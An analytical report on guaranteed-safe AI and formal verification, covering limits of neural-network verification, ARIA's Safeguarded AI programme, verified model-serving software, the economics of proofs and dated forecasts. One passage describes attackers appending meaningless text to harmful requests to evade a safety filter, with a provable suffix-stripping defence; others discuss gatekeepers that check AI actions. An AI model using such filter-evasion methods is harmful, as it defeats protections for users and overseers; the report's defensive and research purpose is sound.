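Many networks consist largely of units that output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a tiny network might compute max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1. The first term ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.5, so a tool that bounds them separately calculates a range of −0.5 to 1 for the result. It can find the true range, 0 to 0.5, by splitting the problem at x = 0.5. Below that point the second term is zero and the result is x, and above it the result is always 0.5. But each unit whose input could be either positive or negative may double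 the number of cases, so n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Modern tools avoid most of this splitting by calculating tighter bounds, though large networks remain difficult to verify.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025. VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, is among the largest networks the competition has used in its test problems. The property to be proved is only that small changes to the pixels of one particular image won't change the label, so each new image needs its own proof.

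That competition tests networks in isolation. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a companion event, with four tools and 12 problems, for controllers whose outputs affect their own later inputs, as they would on a grid. Controllers in this series of events have typically had a few hundred units or fewer. They are harder to verify than isolated networks of similar size because each step begins with the uncertainty left over from the last, so loose bounds soon become useless.

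Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The table gives approximate figures for the best methods published by 2024 that produce a definite proof. The size of a change to an image is measured on the 0-to-255 scale for each colour value.

| Changes the proof must cover | Correct on unaltered images | Correct, with a proof |
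|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | Over 95% | – |
| Up to 2 | 80% | 63% |
| Up to 8 | 53% | 35% |

A network trained to withstand a change of 8, which is hard for a person to see, gets nearly half of the unaltered images wrong. The training has to keep the calculated bounds tight, which rules out many settings of the network that would classify images better. Verified kernels and compilers, by contrast, run somewhat slower but still give the right answers. Another method adds random noise to copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. It works on larger networks, but each answer takes thousands of runs and the guarantee is only probabilistic.

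The guarantees for language models are narrower still. No one appears to have proved that any frontier model avoids a broad category of harmful output. Proofs about transformers, the type of network behind these models, have covered tiny models, such as one trained to pick the largest of a few numbers.

A filter placed in front of a language model can come with a provable guarantee. Attackers sometimes append meaningless text to a harmful request so that the filter fails to recognise it. Suppose the system runs the filter on the whole prompt and on 20 shortened versions, with the last one, two, and so on up to 20 tokens removed, and refuses if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a request that the filter would have flagged, one of the versions is the original request, so the system refuses. This guarantee holds however complicated the networks are, but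 it doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter would have missed without the added text.

### Can the models be good enough?

Critics mostly attack the world model. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim". Dalrymple and colleagues also want a portfolio of methods, so the disagreement is about how much the guarantees can cover. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the critics' case in more detail, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers it point by point.

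Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that any guarantee about an AI in the physical world will be about a simplified and uncertain picture of that world. The co-author accepts this but replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature may be reliable even if it can't predict the temperature. Similarly, the grid example sets a limit on the disturbance without predicting it. The reply is convincing where engineers know good limits, but it doesn't provide limits where they are missing.

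The same reasoning answers part of Dickson's complaint about data. Dickson says a prover would need detailed measurements of the starting state of everything relevant, which nobody has. The co-author responds that only exact predictions need complete measurements, while a cautious model can start from a range. Starting from a range helps more with a power grid, where instruments measure frequency continuously, than with a human body, where a range wide enough to be safe might allow both recovery and death.

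The sharpest disagreement was over biology. Dickson doubts that anyone could build a DNA synthesiser that is provably unable to make something harmful, because predicting what a new virus does would mean simulating an entire body. The co-author says it would be enough to check each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies and miss sequences that do harm in other ways, such as by coding for a toxin. The co-author concedes that a full system of this kind is beyond current capabilities.

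Dickson also objects that no comparable proof exists for any engineered system. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars came with proofs about its code, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. The co-author grants that existing verified systems took a great deal of labour and are simpler than the ones guaranteed-safe AI needs. The co-author also argues that a proof can fall short of certainty and still be more than a rough estimate, since it can establish that the chance of failure is at most 1%. That bound still depends on the world model, as the grid calculation shows.

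The co-author expects AI to make modelling much faster, while Dickson thinks it won't help enough until it is already dangerous. Events since then partly support both. Agents have made proofs far cheaper, as the co-author hoped. But the agent that modelled Linux for Ebner's JavaScript engine made two optimistic mistakes, even though Linux is much better documented than a power grid or a cell. A second agent found the mistakes, so AI may also help to check models.

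Dickson asks how anyone would know, even with a sound proof, that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The co-author suggests cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. Both could work, though someone would have to trust the factory that made the hardware.

The two sides end up closer than their titles suggest. The co-author recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well, but doesn't think it suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The approach also isn't meant for an AI that could discover and exploit new physics, since no existing world model would include what that AI could do.

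### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was the largest test of these ideas. ARIA (2025) described it as a £59 million effort to build a general method for producing AI with quantitative guarantees. In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple promised to demonstrate, in at least one field, AI that would outperform existing operations and be more robust, with potential benefits worth billions of pounds.

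Dalrymple's larger political aim was to create a scientific consensus that powerful AI could work safely behind gatekeepers, which might persuade governments and companies to accept that restriction. Dalrymple thought they might agree if the whole effort took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine-learning research, and applications. ARIA planned to give a single organisation £18 million for the machine-learning part, but cancelled this funding in 2025, close to the 1 October deadline for applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the money was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and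 Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been chosen.

Ammann, the new programme director, confirms in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million went to the tools instead. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. AI is making attacks easier, and the HACMS helicopter had already shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. For a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

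This change brings the programme much closer to the work in the cost record. A firewall's specification concerns which messages may pass, so it needs no model of human behaviour and no definition of injury. The change also removed a useful test. The machine-learning part was supposed to train a controller that did better in simulation than uncertified ones, in answer to people who say that provably safe AI could never be economically competitive. ARIA stopped that part before choosing anyone to do the work, so the test was never run.

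Ammann still hopes to reach power grids and other physical systems before the programme ends in late 2027. For these, the tools would support neural certificates, functions that give each state of the system a number whose changes show that the system stays safe. In the grid example, |x| can serve as the certificate, because the backup always reduces it when it is above 0.4. Nobody could write such a function by hand for a grid with thousands of generators, so an AI would train a neural network to do the job. Ammann expects checking a certificate to take far less work than finding it. The checker would still have to prove a property of the network over every possible state, so the limits on network verification would apply too.

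### Keystone: verifying the software that serves language models

Keystone, a project from ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call, deals directly with language models. Donaldson and collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL are using AI and proof assistants to build verified software for serving these models to customers. Because so many businesses and governments now rely on language models, an attack that shuts down this software could do serious damage. So could a fault that exposes one customer's text to another whose request is running on the same chip.

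The specification is the model's function for choosing the next token. Software that computed it directly would be too slow, so servers take shortcuts. They reuse earlier results when two requests begin with the same words, scatter each conversation's working data around memory to save space, and process many customers' requests together. The proof has to show that none of these shortcuts changes the answer. For example, if the server reused results from a different opening, one customer's text could influence another's reply.

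Rounding complicates the specification. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while adding the same three numbers in another order gives 1. Grouping requests differently can change the order of additions inside the model. The specification must either fix the order, which may slow the server, or allow a small error, which can change the reply when two tokens are almost equally likely.

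A correct server delivers whatever the model produces, including dangerous advice. The team could also prove that every reply passes through a safety filter before it leaves the server. That proof would not establish whether the filter recognises a poison recipe, because the filter is another neural network.

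## Whether and when guaranteed-safe systems could compete

Advocates and critics of guaranteed-safe AI often have different products in mind. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to show that guarantees are feasible, and to powerful general AI to show that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds concedes that these are often different advocates. Still, anyone asking whether guaranteed-safe AI can compete has to say which of at least three products they mean:

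- **Verified software:** an unverified frontier model writes ordinary software together with a proof that it meets its specification.
- **Gatekept AI:** an AI does one bounded job, such as balancing a power grid, and its actions take effect only if a gatekeeper approves them.
- **A guaranteed assistant:** a general assistant or agent comes with a guarantee about its effects on the world.

### How each product compares with its unguaranteed rival

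| | Verified software | Gatekept AI | Guaranteed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra build cost | The proof and its specification | A verified gatekeeper, plus a world model and specification for each domain | A model of nearly everything the assistant could affect, and a definition of harm |
| Delay per action | None, though the program may run more slowly | Milliseconds to check a simple action, possibly hours to find a difficult proof | The same, for every message and action |
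| Range of tasks | Any program that someone can specify precisely | One domain | Only tasks for which someone can define and model harm |
| Value to the buyer | Fewer bugs and break-ins | Safe automation of work that people now supervise closely | Very large, if anyone could supply it |

A company that sells verified software can use a frontier model's full ability, because the proof is about the program and not the model that wrote it. But the proof takes extra time and money to produce. Rinard's agent took roughly four to nine times as long to write compiler optimisations with proofs as without them.

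How long a gatekeeper delays an AI depends on whether each action needs a new proof. *Emergent Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a solver typically checked an AI's output in under 15 milliseconds. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 135 test cases, but a delay that short would hardly matter to a grid controller that acts once a minute. Finding a proof can take far longer. An agent took nearly five hours to prove the hardest Iris lemma. That is too slow for the controller, so its designers need a safety condition that the gatekeeper can check by simple calculation.

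Rejected actions could cost more than the gatekeeper itself. Ammann estimates that uses such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design could each be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If an AI would save a grid operator £200 million a year, but an overcautious gatekeeper rejects good proposals worth a tenth of that, the operator loses £20 million a year. Verifying a 10,000-line gatekeeper at the xv6 project's $32 a line would cost only about $320,000. Gatekept AI will therefore compete mainly on how closely its world model fits the real grid.

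The operator may be unwilling or not allowed to run an AI without safety guarantees. Gatekept AI then only has to beat the existing controllers and staff, which is much easier than matching an unrestrained AI.

A guaranteed assistant has no such advantage, because almost anyone can already use an unguaranteed one. It would also have to turn down a lot of work. A commenter on the reply to critics asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if an AI could take only tasks whose answers it could prove correct and unique, but nobody in the discussion offered a figure.

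The same disagreement came up in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024). Omohundro argued that an AI that can't prove its actions safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting." A commenter replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. Both could be right, since a rule can be good for safety and still put whoever follows it at a disadvantage.

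Proving the language model itself safe would avoid having to check every action, but the computation required looks prohibitive. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) calls this approach a "nonstarter". In the research it discusses, the computation needed for proofs about tiny models grew almost with the cube of the model's width (the number of values used to represent each token). At that rate, a model 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much computation.

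In the essay's preferred arrangement, the AI can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that it meets a specification people have written. Such a system could well be competitive, but it turns the assistant into a supplier of verified software.

### When a guarantee pays for itself

Let p be the yearly chance of a serious failure, L the loss it would cause and e the share of the risk that a proof removes. If the first proof costs P, and updating it and running slower software cost m a year, the proof pays for itself over T years when

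peLT > P + mT.

Suppose a company has a 10,000-line program that approves payments. Each year there is a 2% chance that thieves will steal $20 million through it. Half of this risk comes from bugs that a proof would rule out, and the rest from causes such as stolen passwords. Over five years, the proof avoids an expected loss of

0.02 × 0.5 × $20 million × 5 = $1 million.

The table assumes that updating the proof each year costs a tenth of its original price and that the slower running speed costs $20,000 a year. The first column uses the $32 a line estimated for xv6, and the second uses seL4's 2009 rate of 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, at $200,000 per person-year.

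| | With AI agents | At seL4's 2009 rate |
|---|---|---|
| First proof | $320,000 | $4.6 million |
| Five years of updates | $160,000 | $2.3 million |
| Five years of slower running | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total overhead | $580,000 | $7.0 million |
| Expected loss avoided | $1 million | $1 million |
| Yearly risk of theft at which the proof breaks even | 1.2% | 14.0% |

With agents the company gains $420,000, but in 2009 it would have lost $6.0 million. The risk and the loss are invented, but the fall in the break-even point doesn't depend on them, so a program no longer has to be at extreme risk to be worth verifying.

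The result changes if the company's customers bear most of the loss. If the company bears only a quarter of it, the proof saves the company $250,000 but costs $580,000, so the company won't buy it, even though the company and its customers together would be better off with it. The proof is worth its price to the company only if the company bears at least 58% of the loss.

The proof also has to address the failures that occur in practice, and in this example it must remove at least 29% of the risk. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes the theft of $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service. Attackers compromised a single outside verifier, which then signed a forged message. KelpDAO's code worked as designed, so proving it correct against a specification that trusted the verifier would not have prevented the theft. Runtime Verification, which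 sells formal verification, argues that writing a specification makes developers list everyone they trust. That might have exposed the weakness, but the benefit would have come from writing the specification rather than from the proof.

A dispute over cryptographic libraries shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge how much protection verification provides. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reported five new vulnerabilities in three of CE Labs' libraries. CE Labs answered that nobody had found a bug in the code it had verified. If so, the proofs worked, but a customer who installs a whole library is still exposed to bugs in the unverified parts.

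### Kleppmann's prediction and the first year of evidence

In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann used much the same comparison to forecast that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs had been lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them. Users bear the cost of many bugs, which gives developers even less reason to pay for proof. Kleppmann added that even if developers had borne the whole cost of bugs, proof would usually have been too expensive, as it is in the 2009 column above.

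Kleppmann expected AI to make proofs far cheaper and to increase the need for them, because people couldn't carefully review all the code that AI was writing. Kleppmann could imagine AI fully automating proof within a few years. After that, the main obstacle would be cultural, because most engineers still thought formal methods were impractical.

The prediction about cost has held up well. The xv6, SafeJIT and secunet projects all reported large labour savings within a year, although each still needed an expert supervisor.

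Adoption is harder to judge. The clearest change of mind comes from Jane Street, a trading firm known for its careful programming. In *Formal methods and the future of programming*, Minsky (2026) writes that he told people for 25 years that the firm wasn't interested in formal methods, and that it now is. Jane Street had found that strict type systems, which rule out some errors before a program runs, were especially useful when AI agents wrote the code, because they left people less to check and gave the agents better feedback. The firm expects more powerful proof techniques to add to both benefits, and it is hiring engineers to build tools for the whole firm.

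Jane Street is an unusually easy place to start using formal verification because it controls the programming language it uses and employs programmers who are ready to try the method. It also runs its own software and loses money when that software fails. The same is largely true of Amazon, which, according to Runtime Verification, applies automated reasoning to every deployment of its S3 storage service. Both companies fit Kleppmann's point about who bears the cost of bugs. A company that sells software and disclaims responsibility for its faults has less reason to verify it.

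Some verification work does aim to protect the public. For example, the Beneficial AI Foundation has started a project to verify the Rust code of the messaging app Signal in Lean. But Galois, a verification company, still describes verified systems as rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another. Galois has a commercial reason to say that more work is needed, but it has at least as much reason to claim that its methods are already in wide use.

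Kleppmann predicted that verification would become mainstream but set no deadline, so the prediction hasn't failed. A year later, verification wasn't mainstream, but it was attracting serious interest from companies that had ignored it.

### Unguaranteed AI keeps getting better and cheaper

A guaranteed-safe system has to compete with the unguaranteed systems on sale when it is ready, not those that existed when its development began. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

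These figures are approximate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the performance level. Benchmark scores also leave out some of the cost of real work, such as failed attempts and human checking.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after AI first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price initially falls 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If guaranteeing a new product's safety delays its release by six months, unguaranteed rivals may by then offer the same ability for about a ninth of the original price.

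To catch up on price, a guaranteed system must get cheaper faster than its rival does. Suppose it costs r times as much for the same task. If its price falls g-fold a year and the rival's price falls u-fold, the two prices meet after

ln r / ln(g/u)

years. With r = 50 and u = 13, a guaranteed system whose price also falls 13-fold a year never catches up. If its price falls 20-fold a year, it catches up in about nine years.

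Many buyers won't need guaranteed systems to become as cheap as unguaranteed ones. Suppose a task costs $50 with a guarantee and $1 without, and both prices fall 13-fold each year. After two years, they would be about 30 cents and 0.6 cents. A hospital might pay 30 cents for a guarantee it couldn't afford at $50. A company that runs the task billions of times would still care that the guaranteed version costs 50 times as much.

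It is harder for a guaranteed-safe system to catch up with its competitors on ability than on price. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its index of AI capabilities. General assistants therefore still have a lot of room to improve, and a guaranteed assistant would have to catch up while they kept improving. A power grid, by contrast, can only be run so efficiently, and once unguaranteed controllers get close to that limit, a gatekept one has time to catch up.

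Stronger models also write better proofs. Tegmark reports that success on one automatic verification test rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When a better model becomes available, the operator of a gatekept AI can put it behind the same gatekeeper and use it to improve the world model.

Falling prices can also make it worth waiting to buy. If the payment company delays its proof by a year, it loses $200,000 of protection but saves $52,000 in updates and running costs. Waiting therefore pays only if the price of the first proof falls by at least $148,000, or 46%. Tokens made up nearly half of the estimated xv6 bill, so if they became 13 times cheaper and labour costs stayed the same, the proof would cost about 44% less. That is slightly too small a drop to justify waiting, so the company should buy now. Customers with less at stake may keep postponing a proof that is already worth its price.

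### What liability, procurement and regulation could change

Liability could solve the problem of losses that fall on customers. In the payment example, a law that made the company pay for 60% of thefts instead of 25% would be enough to make it buy the proof. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion could cause $100 billion of damage, it would pay for at most 1% of it. Compulsory insurance would help, provided insurers could tell a useful proof from a useless one.

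Procurement may be the quickest route, since it doesn't always need a new law. A government could require verified firewalls in its contracts for water systems, and every bidder would face the same cost. Large orders would also spread the cost of the specification over many installations. Ammann points out that a proof is useful only to the extent that other people are willing to act on it, so buyers would need good evidence that the proof describes the system they received.

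The company Runtime Verification says that regulation brought formal methods into aerospace, nuclear power and medical devices, while economics is bringing them into other software. Regulating AI like aviation could remove cheaper systems that lack safety guarantees from a market.

Regulation couldn't supply a missing world model. If regulators demanded a guarantee that nobody knew how to produce, they would in effect be banning the product. That might be the right decision for some AI systems, but it wouldn't make guaranteed ones competitive. Developers in countries without the rule could also continue without guarantees, and Ammann has become less hopeful about a timely international agreement.

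There is little evidence about which legal measures would work. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) say the effectiveness of existing proposals is uncertain. They consulted 24 US experts to identify the most promising ones.

### Forecasts and bets so far

| Made | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
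| September 2023 | Tegmark and Omohundro: building AI that provably meets human requirements "will soon be technically feasible" | No deadline, and nobody has done it for a general AI |
| July 2024 | Goldhaber and Omohundro, citing many researchers: AI will prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in about two years | Roughly right |
| July 2024 | Goldhaber and Omohundro: in two years, AI may turn a specification for an industrial controller into verified software in an afternoon | Right for some small programs, too early for larger systems |
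| 2024 | Hatfield-Dodds: nobody will produce a provably unpickable mechanical lock by the end of 2026 | Due in less than four weeks, and very likely right |
| April 2025 | Heiser: nobody will soon verify a kernel like seL4 at much lower cost | In serious doubt since the xv6 proof |
| December 2025 | Kleppmann: verification will probably become mainstream in the foreseeable future | Interest has grown, but it isn't mainstream |

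The lock is the only one of these projects that anyone has bet on. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested it as a project combining security with mechanical engineering. Hatfield-Dodds called it a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach and offered to bet against it. Omohundro declined, explaining that the list described projects that should happen, not ones that would. A co-author of the 2024 guaranteed-safe AI framework accepted the bet, risking $1,000 to win $10,000.

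Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified lock design that rules out mechanical picking and made at least three working copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If someone produces such a lock, experts can study the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to pick it.

At those odds, the co-author needed only a 9.1% chance of winning to break even. The co-author had expected at least one relevant project on physical security to start within six months and, after seeing none, put the chance below 10%. No qualifying lock appears to exist, so the bet is likely to end because nobody seriously tried to build one. That is weaker evidence against guaranteed-safe AI than a failed attempt would be, but it does suggest that even supporters found other work more worthwhile.

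The bettors had trouble with the specification before anyone had designed a lock. One commenter asked whether using a custom-built device would count as picking, and another suggested a key-shaped machine with electronic sensors and adjustable cuts. Readers of Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) had a similar argument about a different lock, and one held that a lock can be unpickable only if someone limits the picker's effort.

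Goldhaber and Omohundro also described a hopeful scenario for 2025, in which an AI that rewrites code with proofs spreads widely and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. They presented it as a possibility, and it didn't happen. Runtime Verification reports that a researcher at Anthropic used a simple script to have a model find 500 serious vulnerabilities, and showed that frontier models can find flaws in code that people had reviewed for decades.

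Forecasters have so far done well at predicting AI's progress in proving things, but badly when their forecasts also depended on people replacing existing software or building a physical object.

### Conditional forecasts

The forecasts below are this report's own judgements, not figures from the works cited. Each probability is the chance that the product passes its test by the end of the range. All the forecasts assume that AI keeps improving, that no catastrophe or general halt to AI development occurs, and that no law requires a guarantee.

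| Product | Test of competitiveness | Years | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software | Buyers routinely choose verified versions of small security-critical components, at no more than twice the cost of well-tested unverified ones | 2027–2030 | 70% |
| Gatekept AI | A commercial operator runs a frontier model behind a proof-checking gatekeeper in a physical system, and keeps at least 90% of the benefit of running it without one | 2029–2035 | 40% |
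| Guaranteed assistant | A general assistant has a quantitative guarantee against a broad class of real-world harm, and can do at least 90% of what a frontier system can do at no more than twice the price | 2032–2040 | 5% |

The forecast for verified software assumes that agents will soon need much less expert supervision, and that most of these components will have a published standard to serve as a specification. It doesn't cover ordinary business software, whose requirements are vaguer and whose bugs cost less. The most informative test would be for an ordinary engineering team to build the same component with and without proof, test both versions to the same standard, and publish the full costs. If the verified version still cost five times as much, the forecast probability should fall to about 35%.

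The main assumption for gatekept AI is that at least one valuable domain has a world model conservative enough to trust and precise enough to let most good actions through. Power grids and warehouses look like the best candidates. The probability for gatekept AI is well below that for verified software because operators replace such systems slowly and because ARIA stopped the part of its programme that would have tested this directly. A year-long trial on a real system would change the forecast most, especially if it reported how often the gatekeeper rejected safe actions. Either a good result or a law requiring gatekeepers in critical infrastructure should raise the probability to about 65%.

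The guaranteed assistant needs a definition of harm that holds up under determined attempts to exploit it, and a model of human behaviour broad enough to be true but narrow enough to permit useful work. Nobody has a convincing plan for either. The 5% forecast mostly reflects the possibility that much more capable AI will find one. Making proofs easier to produce shouldn't change the forecast much on its own. The forecast should rise sharply if someone published a guarantee covering an assistant's effects on real people in even one open-ended job, such as giving medical advice, and independent experts with frontier models spent a year failing to find a serious harm that it allowed.
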